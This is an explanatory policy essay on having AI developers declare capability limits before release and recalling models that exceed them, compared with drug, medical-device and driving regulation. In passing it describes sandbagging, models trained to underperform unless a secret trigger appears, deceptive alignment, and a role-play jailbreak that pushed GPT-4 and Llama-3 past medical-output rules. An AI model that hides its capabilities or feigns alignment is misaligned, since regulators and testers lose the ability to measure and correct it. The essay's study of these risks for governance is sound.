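# Declaring an AI model's intended capabilities and recalling models that exceed them

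## The idea of recalling a model that exceeds its declared capabilities

Developers test a new AI model for some weeks before they release it. Millions of people may then use it, for purposes the testers never considered and with tools the testers did not have, and some of those people get it to do things its developer thought it could not do. One response, based on the rules for medicines and cars, would be to have the developer state before release the limits of what the model can do, called its declared envelope. A capability later demonstrated outside that envelope, called an exceedance, would be a ground for restricting the model or taking it out of use.

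### Six steps

The scheme has six steps: declare, test, release, watch, judge and act. Suppose a developer declares that a new model, given a command line and a thousand dollars' worth of computing time, cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. This gives testers a specific task, set of tools and budget, and they spend weeks trying to prove the developer wrong. They then pass on a corrected declaration and a record of what they tried. If the developer had declared only that the model's hacking ability was "limited", no test or later discovery could have shown that the model exceeded it.

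The developer then releases the model on terms that match the tests, covering which tools customers may connect, whether they may train it further and how many requests they may send. The developer collects usage data, complaints and published research, and looks for signals, meaning patterns that suggest a problem and call for investigation. Somebody then has to reproduce the result, check it against the wording of the declaration and decide how much it matters. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, offered a standard for that decision. It counts a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm above what people could do without it. A model that is unexpectedly good at Welsh verse may have exceeded its envelope, if the envelope covers verse,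 but no action is needed. If the model turns out to be good at breaking into hospital computer systems, the finding goes to whoever has power over the model, whether developer or government, and they choose a response.

### Capability, tendency, safeguards and intended use

Arguments about such a scheme go wrong when people confuse what a model can do, what it tends to do, what its safeguards let through and what its maker sells it for. Suppose a breeder sells a dog as a family pet, which is its intended use. The dog can clear a five-foot fence, which is a capability, but most days it sleeps by the back door, which is a tendency. The six-foot fence round the garden is a safeguard. If the breeder declared that the dog could not clear four feet, the dog exceeds its declared capability, even if it has jumped five feet only once and has never left the garden. Its laziness and the tall fence affect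 whether anyone should worry, but they do not make the declaration true.

How high the dog jumps also depends on what people offer it. A tester with a dry biscuit may record three feet, and a neighbour with a steak may get five. Getting the dog to show what it can do is called elicitation, and the two-foot difference is an elicitation gap. With a model, the steak is a better prompt, a useful tool, a hundred attempts instead of one, or some further training. The same dog may clear six feet if there is a crate beside the fence. A language model's crate is its scaffold, or agent framework, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, plans and repeated attempts. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes the simplest kind as prompting the model many times and submitting only the most successful result.

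A declaration that leaves out the tools is therefore incomplete. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for how companies should account for the models they run in-house, requires any argument that relies on a model's lack of capability to allow for later training, added tools, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Testers can separate capability from safeguards by testing two versions of a model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes a pre-mitigation model, which refuses no request and so ideally shows everything it can do, from a post-mitigation model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers may train for helpfulness and refusal in one process, in which case they have to build a separate "helpful-only" version without refusals. This is worth the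 effort because tests on the refusing version measure its safeguards, and a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past them, can give users access to capabilities those tests didn't reveal.

The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, bases an AI system's "intended purpose" on the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose, so a system can fall short by failing at its purpose but not by having extra capabilities. For example, a customer-service system that can also write working attack code still achieves its purpose. The Act does measure capability in its definition of "high-impact capabilities", but it compares a model with the most advanced models on record rather than with what the provider declared.

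### Recall and withdrawal

The same article distinguishes recall from withdrawal. A recall is any measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable its use. A withdrawal aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A 2026 amendment added new terms to the article without changing these two, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

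The distinction comes from physical goods, which may be in shops or in customers' homes, and how well it applies to AI models depends on where they run. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers and customers never hold a copy, so switching it off ends both supply and use. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline this way under a US order in June 2026. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download and run. Its developer can withdraw it by taking down the download page, but copies already downloaded keep working.

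Anderljung and colleagues give two early cases of how little control a developer may keep over a model. In February 2023, Meta announced the language model LLaMa and let researchers apply for its parameters. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms. Stanford researchers then used LLaMa to build an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. They took their model offline over concerns about cost and safety, but the code and instructions for reproducing it stayed public.

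### Where the idea came from

Parts of the idea had been proposed by the spring of 2023. At a US Senate hearing on 16 May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a federal agency that would review AI systems before release, assess how they perform in the real world and recall flawed ones, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing*. In remarks broadcast by PBS, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Both men wanted models to be withdrawn for flaws or breaches of safety standards, rather than for failing to match their developers' declarations. In December 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* examined what regulators of AI models could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration.

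Anderljung and colleagues explained why models can turn out to have unexpected abilities. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but specific abilities, such as arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared abruptly (other researchers dispute this finding). The range of possible tasks is too wide to test exhaustively. After release, customers can bring out more abilities by retraining models on their own data, connecting them to search engines, and finding better prompts, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. The paper cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of the things the model can do.

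Their remedy was to repeat the risk assessment whenever significant new information about capabilities turns up, and to update the safeguards. If an assessment found no severe risks but left notable uncertainty, they suggested monitoring the model carefully for perhaps twelve months, after which it could count as posing no severe risk. Twelve months looks short given one of their own examples, though it involves a fault rather than a new ability. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

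*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a company should do on the day of such a discovery. A deployment correction is any action on a released model in response to a newly found danger, from limiting some users to shutting the model down. Under the paper's plan, which is based on how computer-security teams handle intrusions, developers decide in advance what will trigger action. In one invented example, a company raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour. Agents built on its model used to stall a few minutes into each hour, but now they run without interruption. Start-ups sell them widely, and the company learns from the press that political groups are using them to destabilise a small country's government. It restores the limit, with exceptions for customers such as emergency services, and lifts it again some months later. Raising the limit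 changed what people could do with the model, even though the model itself stayed the same.

O'Brien and colleagues do not tie their triggers to a declaration. The closest they come is a footnote about guidance from the US standards institute NIST on deactivating AI systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". They limit their plan to models whose developer, or another party upstream, controls access, because they regard access restrictions on open-source models as largely unenforceable. Two years later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still listed deployment corrections among the field's unsolved problems.

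In the 2023 post *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that developers who really understand a model should be able to predict what it will do. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Under the proposal, a government would supply new prompts, and the developers would have to predict those probabilities without running the model and without help from any AI they could not predict equally well. Their average error across the prompts, measured on the logarithms of the probabilities, would have to stay within a fixed tolerance. The average could give extra weight to prompts that matter more, such as attempts to turn the model into an agent.

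Turner conceded that the test was extremely strict. Without serious effort, probably no one could predict even a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters, which was tiny by the standards of the time. Commenters raised more serious problems. A developer could train a model to act stupid unless the prompt contained a secret string, much as Volkswagen's cars ran clean only in the emissions laboratory. A deceptive model might imitate ordinary web text, and so be easy to predict, until it had a good opportunity to do something else. And a developer who could reliably predict that a model would do harm would pass the test. Turner accepted this last point, since the test was for predictability and not safety, and in June 2023 withdrew the claim that passing it would be enough to justify release. In March 2024 Turner stopped endorsing the proposal because he no longer believed in deceptive alignment,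 the idea that a model might feign good behaviour in training while pursuing some other goal.

The post includes neither a list of capabilities nor a recall. One commenter came closer than Turner to the idea of declared limits on a model's capabilities, suggesting that developers promise their model will not do a particular thing even when an independent team with unrestricted access tries to make it. Turner replied that developers should do this too.

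*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) later developed part of this scheme. It sketches an "inability argument", which holds that a system is acceptable because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The argument breaks that claim down into capability red lines, with evidence that the system has not crossed them. This comes very close to declaring the limits of a model's capabilities, but it is harder to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. In *AI governance challenges part 1*, the think tank CFG gives the example of lying: one lie in a hundred tests is strong evidence that a model can lie, while a hundred honest answers show only that it did not lie on those occasions.

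Companies' own safety policies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as predefined capabilities at which a model needs additional safety measures. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) finds them in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Thresholds resemble envelopes, but a developer expects to cross thresholds as its models improve, and prepares stronger safeguards in advance. If a model exceeds its envelope, its developer was wrong about what it could do.

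*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) addresses that kind of error. It defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of a model's design, and proposes setting that scope in model cards, the standard documents that describe a model and its intended uses. An adjudication process would decide which reports are valid, and the outcome would be a published flaw report rather than a recall.

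*Certified Safe* comes nearest to the full scheme. It describes an imaginary Federal AI Administration modeled on the US government's certification of aircraft. Before training a very large model, the developer would submit estimates of its performance at successive stages, with tolerance ranges. The developer would have reason to estimate accurately, because high estimates would bring unnecessary safety measures and low ones would risk a pause in training or closer scrutiny. A model that passed its tests would receive a deployment card setting out the conditions of lawful release. Afterwards the agency and the developer would repeat the capability tests with the most advanced elicitation available, and the agency could suspend or revoke the certificate. But revocation would follow from inspections of the developer's compliance with the card, so it is not clear that a developer that met every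 condition would lose anything if its model exceeded the estimates.

None of these works combines declaring capabilities and recalling models that exceed them into a single scheme, so the scheme has to be assembled from their parts. Whether it could work depends partly on whether a developer can write a declaration that is specific enough to be proved wrong but is not often breached by harmless surprises. *Certified Safe* counts drafting a complete list of requirements, and showing that a model meets each one, among the challenges that could defeat approval regulation without significant further work. Regulators of medical AI face a narrower form of the problem, which is how to define, maintain and enforce the intended purpose of systems whose functions can change over time. The UK's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* describes this question as critical and unresolved.

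It may also be hard to notice in time that a model has exceeded its declared capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues warn that developers may have more data than they can handle, that skilled attackers may evade monitoring, and that automated systems can fail rapidly once they start to.

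## What a developer can declare about a model before release

A developer can declare what a model is for, what it cannot do, or what its safeguards will block. For a model sold as a programming assistant, the developer might list the intended uses as writing, explaining and debugging code. It might also declare that the model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. The blocked behaviours might include writing ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

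Different events prove these declarations wrong. If a customer gets past the safeguards and has the assistant write ransomware, the list of blocked behaviours was wrong. The ceiling may still be right, since writing ransomware is a different task from breaking into a network. If a tester gets a version without refusals to break into such a network, the ceiling was wrong, even if no customer could have done the same with the version on sale. Neither event contradicts the list of intended uses, which is wrong if the assistant is bad at debugging or the developer starts selling it for something else. A customer who uses it to plan a burglary has probably broken the terms of service, but the list of intended uses is still accurate.

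### Intended uses

The law mostly requires lists of uses. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what every provider of a general-purpose model must include in its technical documentation, starting with the tasks the model "is intended to perform" and the kinds of AI system it can go into. *Annex XII* has the same wording for the information providers give to companies building products on the model.

Providers can meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Its *Model Documentation Form* has a field for intended uses, with a recommended length of 200 words. Providers may list the uses they intend or the uses they restrict or prohibit, and may enter "N/A" if neither would be compatible with the model's licence. The suggested entries include translation, programming assistance and "variety of natural language tasks", the last of which seems to cover almost anything a language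 model could do with text.

Under the Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, providers give this information to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. The chapter only encourages providers to consider publishing it. Providers also keep old versions of the information for ten years after the model's release, which would at least let the AI Office check what a provider originally declared.

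California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release such a model. The report must include the model's "intended uses" and any restrictions that apply to users generally, but the law doesn't specify how detailed either must be.

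*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a fuller declaration, in which developers would tell governments which tasks a model performs and which they expect it to perform, along with usage trends and statistics. A government could then see when customers had started using a model for something its developer had not expected. The usage figures would not reveal abilities that no customer had tried to use.

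Even a long, careful list of uses does not limit what a general-purpose model can do. The EU AI Act defines such a model by its competence at many different tasks, regardless of how the provider brings it to market. A developer also cannot easily separate the wanted abilities from the unwanted ones, since a model that can find software flaws for someone fixing them can also find them for an attacker. Declared uses matter more in medicine, where regulators examine the evidence for a product's stated purpose before it goes on sale.

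### Blocked behaviours

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) covers the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to send the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time they put a model on the market. The report must describe the model's capabilities and expected use, and explain how the developer intends the model to behave, including the topics on which it should refuse instructions.

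Whether anyone can tell that a model has broken a refusal rule depends on how the rule is worded. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, gives the example of a rule against helping people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the model explains in general terms how a nerve agent affects the body, it is unclear whether it has broken the rule. Adding that the ban covers "even general factual information" would make clear that it has. Chan argues that the code requires this much detail wherever the detail could significantly affect the risks. Developers might also leave intended behaviours out of the model report, so Chan suggests checking it against their advertising. If a company advertises that its model can work alone for long periods, it presumably has some intentions about how independently the model should act.

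Companies sometimes act when a model departs from its intended behaviour. Chan cites OpenAI, which reversed an update to its model GPT-4o after noticing that the model had become sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's description of how it should behave.

Anthropic published a much more detailed list for Claude Fable 5 after returning the model to service. The list describes what the model's cybersecurity classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for dangerous uses, should block. It sorts uses into four categories, several of which refer to vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and exploits (code that takes advantage of those flaws).

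| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malicious software; sabotage of power or water systems; evading antivirus software; attacks on the internet's backbone | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (staging an attack to test a system's defences); writing exploits; security assessments of industrial control systems or payment networks; "high-uplift" vulnerability finding | Block requests until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
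| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; installing security patches; analysing logs; taking malicious software apart to study it | Allow requests, with some blocked by mistake |

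Anthropic prohibits uses that help attackers far more than defenders. Some of these also have legitimate purposes (defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software, for example), but Anthropic considers the potential harm too great. High-risk dual uses are part of the daily work of security professionals. Whether they are crimes depends on who is doing the work and with whose permission, which is hard to establish from a request alone.

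The classifiers block many low-risk requests because Anthropic has set a "safety margin", which stops some harmless work so that fewer dangerous requests get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Fable 5 would clearly violate Anthropic's list if it wrote working ransomware for a customer. Writing an exploit would also violate it, at least under Anthropic's current policy. But no single response to a low-risk request could violate the list, because Anthropic expects the classifiers to allow some of these requests and block others, without saying in what proportion. Helping with an ordinary scam would not violate it either, because the list doesn't cover fraud that involves no malicious software. Even for prohibited uses, the list gives no failure rate, so answering one request in ten and answering one in ten million would both count as failures, though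 they would call for very different action.

The list also does not establish what Fable 5 can do. It would be just as accurate if the model could not write ransomware, though a reader may suspect that Anthropic would not bother to block ransomware in that case.

The limit on "high-uplift" vulnerability finding is unusual because it depends on other companies' products. It covers vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find, so the same model behavior can fall under the limit at one time and outside it later. Anthropic's related proposal for grading jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell that month, when by assumption no other tool could, would have given attackers something valuable. The same jailbreak would give them nothing today, because every security scanner detects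 the flaw.

This is sensible as a policy. If attackers can find a flaw with several other models, stopping defenders from finding it with Fable 5 protects nobody. But it is awkward as a declaration because the limit changes when competitors release new models, so an answer that breaks it in March may be acceptable in April. Testers would have to try the same task on every widely available model before calling a result a breach, and Anthropic cannot know at release where the limit will be six months later. A developer could avoid these problems by naming the models used for comparison and the date.

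### Capability ceilings

Developers come closest to declaring ceilings with the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks and finds thresholds in nine. A developer declares a ceiling when it announces that a new model has not reached a threshold, since the threshold alone is not a claim about any particular model.

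It would be hard to prove that a model exceeds most of these ceilings. In the versions METR compared, a model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's threshold for biology and chemistry refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, or help beyond what they could get without the model. Two experts could watch the same novice work with the same model and disagree about whether the help was meaningful. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is developing, whereas xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores.

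OpenAI's threshold has a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's new release doesn't affect it. But the comparison becomes less informative each year, since a model may help a novice far more than the tools of 2021 did and hardly more than the other models now on sale. California's SB 53 excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk information that people can get in similar form from public sources "other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). An answer that people can get only from AI models therefore still counts under SB 53, whereas a rival's release can move a vulnerability out of Anthropic's high-risk category.

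The same law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their assessments of that risk, and the results, in each transparency report. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that tests a model competently and declares a ceiling that the model later exceeds has therefore probably not broken this rule.

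The EU's *Safety and Security Chapter* requires developers to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities. For each risk, there must be at least one tier that the model has not reached, which amounts to a ceiling. In the Model Report, developers must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. They must update the report if something materially undermines the explanation, such as further training, new tools or an increase in the computing power the model uses when it runs. If the developer makes the change itself, it must update the report before putting the changed model on the market.

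If the risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". The Commission's enforcement powers, including recalls, apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Much of the scheme is therefore already in the code. But a recall depends on whether the risk is acceptable, and a developer can be wrong about a capability without the risk becoming unacceptable. The Model Report's description of capabilities also only has to be "high-level". The accompanying test results are much more specific, but they record past tests and do not commit the developer to any claim about future ones.

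### A ceiling that testers can check

A testable ceiling needs five parts: a family of tasks, the tools allowed, a budget for each attempt, a success rate and a level of confidence. For example:

> The model completes fewer than 5% of a named family of expert software-security tasks, at 95% confidence, when it uses public scaffolds and at most $200 of computing per attempt.

Testers set problems from the family of tasks named in the declaration. The declaration does not cover anything else, including biology, persuasion and easier security work. Without a named family, the developer could only declare vaguely that the model's hacking ability is "limited". If every task in the family concerns web browsers, the ability to take over hospital equipment would not count as exceeding the envelope. The family has to be large enough to supply fresh tasks, because testers would be measuring the model's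 memory if the solutions were in its training data.

The tools are harder to specify. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems, offers useful terms for them in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues. The paper calls the resources and opportunities open to a system its "available affordances". It distinguishes a system's absolute capabilities (what it could do given any imaginable affordances) from its contextual capabilities (what it can do with those it has now). A system without an internet connection may have the absolute capability to browse the web but not the contextual one. No tester could check a ceiling on absolute capabilities, because it would cover every tool anyone might ever connect to the model. A developer can therefore realistically declare a ceiling only for stated tools.

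Some tools give a model access to other tools. Sharkey and colleagues use the example of a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers by itself but can browse to an online calculator. They call this a reachable capability. A declaration that allows internet access covers whatever the model can find and use online, so the developer has to specify whether the model has a connection. Similarly, a model that cannot hack by itself may gain some ability to do so if its instructions include the manual for a piece of hacking software. If the declaration doesn't mention tools, a developer who tests the model alone and a customer who tests it inside an agent framework can get opposite results without either making a mistake.

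"Public scaffolds" excludes any that a company or a criminal group has built for its own use. The term also doesn't specify a date. If it means scaffolds that were public on the day of release, testers can check the declaration, but it will soon be out of date. If it includes scaffolds published later, the developer is predicting what software other people will build. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to expand a system's affordances. That suggests fixing the date and requiring a new declaration when the developer itself adds tools.

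The declaration doesn't cover what the model can do for someone willing to spend more than the budget. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, at a cost of up to $10,000. Without a budget, both "5%" and "92%" would be fair descriptions of the same model. The sample declaration should therefore give the model one attempt at each task.

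$200 is also very little compared with what serious attackers can spend. The EU's *Safety and Security Chapter* says developers must protect their models from outside criminals comparable to a team of ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Even if a ceiling at $200 is accurate, a government may learn almost nothing from it about what such a team could do with the model. The developer should also fix the price of computing at the date of release, because otherwise $200 will buy more computing each year.

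The declared success rate determines how to interpret a single success. One lucky run disproves a declaration that a model "cannot" do the tasks, while probably no result would disprove a declaration that it "rarely" succeeds. With a limit of 5%, testers who see one success have to run more tasks to find out whether the model exceeds the limit. But a percentage can hide a serious problem, because a model that always solves one particular task out of thirty and fails the rest stays under 5%, even if that task is the one that worries people most. A developer could also declare a limit of 50% and hardly ever be wrong, which would make the declaration useless as a warning.

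Requiring a confidence level prevents developers from basing a claim on too few tasks. If a model fails all of twenty tasks chosen at random from the family, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To support a claim of less than 5%, testers need enough tasks that a model with a 5% success rate would have at most a 5% chance of failing them all. For *n* tasks, that chance is 0.95^*n*, so they need at least 59. They need at least 93 if the model succeeds once and 124 if it succeeds twice. Fifty-nine attempts at up to $200 each cost at most $11,800 in computing, which any company that can train such a model can afford. The calculation accounts for luck in the choice of tasks and in the model's attempts, but not for testers' failure to bring out the model's full ability.

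A test may also neither support the declaration nor prove it wrong. Suppose a developer declares that a model completes at most 5% of a certain kind of task, and after release an outside group runs 100 new tasks of that kind. If the model completes none or one, the result supports the declaration at 95% confidence. If it completes ten or more, the result shows at the same confidence that the true rate is above 5%. If it completes between two and nine, the result is inconclusive at that confidence level.

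The developer and the regulator therefore need to agree in advance which results count as exceeding the declaration. If a model fails whenever the result doesn't support the declaration, one with a true success rate of 3%, which is within the declared limit, would fail about four times in five. If the group has to prove the declaration wrong, a model with a true rate of 8%, which exceeds the limit, would pass about 72% of the time. Running 1,000 tasks would make both errors much less likely and cost up to $200,000 in computing, but someone would first have to write 1,000 expert security tasks that the model has never seen.

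## How declared uses work for drugs, medical devices and automated driving

Drug companies already declare which conditions a medicine treats, device makers what a device is for, and carmakers which roads and conditions suit their driver-assistance systems. US regulators use these declarations mainly to control what companies claim and how products behave in use. They rarely act against a product just because it can do more than its maker declared.

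### Drugs

A drug's declaration is its list of indications, meaning the conditions it treats and often the kinds of patient it suits. The company drafts the list as part of the drug's label. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks the list against clinical trials and approves an indication only if there is substantial evidence that the drug works for it. The company may then sell the drug and advertise it for the listed conditions.

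With few exceptions, doctors may prescribe an approved drug for any condition they think it will help, including conditions it isn't approved for. This is called off-label use. But the manufacturer may not promote those uses. For example, the FDA first approved gabapentin as an epilepsy drug, and doctors were soon prescribing it for pain, bipolar disorder and much else. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 83% of its use in the US in 2001 was off-label. The manufacturer, Warner-Lambert, had promoted some of these uses. In 2004 it agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $430 million, but gabapentin stayed on sale.

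The ban on promotion has become less strict since then. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned a sales representative's conviction because it rested on truthful speech about off-label uses. The FDA also allows companies, within limits, to send doctors sound scientific publications about such uses.

The usual estimate of off-label use, 21% of prescriptions by office-based doctors, also comes from Radley and colleagues, who found little or no scientific support for 73% of that use. Their data are now 25 years old. In Quebec, where some doctors recorded the reason for each prescription electronically, Eguale and colleagues (2016) found that about 12% of new prescriptions for adults between 2005 and 2009 were off-label. For children in the US, Hoon and colleagues (2019) found that doctors ordered at least one off-label drug at 18.5% of visits between 2006 and 2015. A reasonable estimate is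 therefore that between one in ten and one in five prescriptions for adults outside hospital are off-label, though the rate varies greatly between drugs.

If regulators recalled every drug that doctors used outside its declared purposes, few common drugs would be left. The Quebec study also suggests that such recalls would be a poor way to prevent harm. Patients had more side effects from off-label prescriptions than from approved ones (19.7 against 12.5 per 10,000 patient-months), but the extra risk came from off-label uses that lacked strong evidence. When strong evidence supported the off-label use, the risk was about the same as for approved uses.

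A drug that turns out to do more than its label claims usually benefits its maker. The FDA approved semaglutide for type 2 diabetes in 2017. Patients taking it also lost weight, so its maker ran trials of a higher dose and in 2021 won approval to sell it for obesity. When an unexpected effect is harmful, regulators call it a side effect and may restrict the drug because of the harm. They would have the same reason to act if the company had predicted the effect.

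### Medical devices

For devices, the declared purpose determines whether the FDA has authority over a product. A company can sell flat wooden sticks for craft projects without involving the agency, but the same sticks are medical devices if it sells them to doctors for holding down patients' tongues. The FDA infers this "intended use" from labels, advertisements and what the company's representatives tell customers, and it may also consider the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. Under a 2021 rule, the agency will not conclude that a company intends a new use solely because the company knows that doctors use its approved device that way.

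The FDA reviews most higher-risk devices before they go on sale, comparing the maker's evidence with the device's declared use. Doctors may use a device off-label, as they may with drugs. A maker that wants to market a device for a major new use has to go back to the FDA first. If it doesn't, the agency can send warnings, seize products or go to court.

AI complicates this because the maker may want to retrain its software every few months. Since December 2022, US law has let makers include a predetermined change control plan in their application. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes the FDA's policy as allowing "pre-authorised, bounded updates". In the plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what results would be acceptable, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises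 the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without another application.

Suppose a company sells software that finds bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a fresh set of scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to file a new application, however good the results are.

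These plans resemble a declared envelope in some ways. The maker commits in advance to measurable results, and both the maker and the regulator know which changes need a new review. But the plans typically set minimum results. A version that found 99.9% of bleeds would satisfy the example plan, even if nobody at the company had expected it to do so well. The AI scheme would need maximums, which device makers have little reason to set.

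### General language models that give medical advice

Language models fit this system badly because they can do medical work that nobody sells them for. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, trace this to the models' training on large, varied datasets that aren't specific to medicine. The review *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* notes that applications built on these models can fall outside device regulation if their makers didn't design them for medical purposes. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that general models carry disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, but that the public increasingly does so.

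*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions could stop the large language models GPT-4 and Llama-3 from producing the kind of output that the FDA regulates as a medical device. US law exempts some software that supports health professionals' decisions from this regulation, if they can check the basis for its advice. Under the FDA guidance in force at the time, software generally lost the exemption if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, or advised on an emergency that left no time for checking.

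The researchers gave the models these criteria, sometimes with worked examples, and told them to stay on the exempt side. They then asked for help with preventive care and with emergencies. In preventive care, both models' final answers stayed within the exemption. In emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's were device-like. The researchers also tried a jailbreak in which the user posed as a desperate junior doctor who needed help with a patient. The models' answers were then device-like at these rates:

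| Model | Criteria only | Criteria and worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 68% |
| Llama-3 | 36% | 76% |

With the worked examples, GPT-4 followed the rule somewhat more often and Llama-3 much less often, which suggests that developers can't rely on such examples as a safeguard. The study was small and both models are long out of date, so its percentages are a poor guide to current products. They also measure how the answers would be classified legally, not how good they were. In an emergency, a bystander may be better off with a model that breaks the rule. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania institute where Weissman is a senior fellow, points out that possible benefit.

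The results gave the FDA no obvious grounds for removing either model. The agency regulates products according to their intended use, and a model's ability to diagnose heart attacks doesn't by itself make diagnosis its intended use. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, therefore argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, includes diagnosis from symptoms, which would make it an unregulated medical device. They also argue that it has no real safeguards against likely large-scale use for other purposes. If the FDA accepted their argument, ChatGPT Health would need the agency's approval, though a general chatbot running on the same model might not.

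A company that does declare a medical purpose for a language model must define, estimate, reduce and monitor the product's risks under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general capabilities of these models conflict with that approach, even after a company has adapted them to one medical task. The risks of software that only reads brain scans are much easier to list than those of software that will also discuss a patient's medication, divorce or plan to stop eating.

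Some products break the rules by being too powerful. The FDA limits laser pointers to five milliwatts, for example, and a stronger one is illegal even if it has never damaged anyone's eyes. But the government sets that same limit for every manufacturer, whereas the AI scheme would hold each developer to its own prediction.

### Automated driving

Carmakers come closer to declaring limits on what a product does. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it for, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The maker writes it, and no US agency has to approve it before the car goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and require a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk.

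Most systems on sale in the US are at "Level 2" on the industry's scale of automation. They can steer while braking or accelerating, but under NHTSA's definition the driver "must remain fully and continuously engaged". Using one outside the conditions it was designed for doesn't necessarily break any law. A driver who switches on a motorway system in a village may only be misusing it, and regulators then have to decide whether the carmaker should have prevented that.

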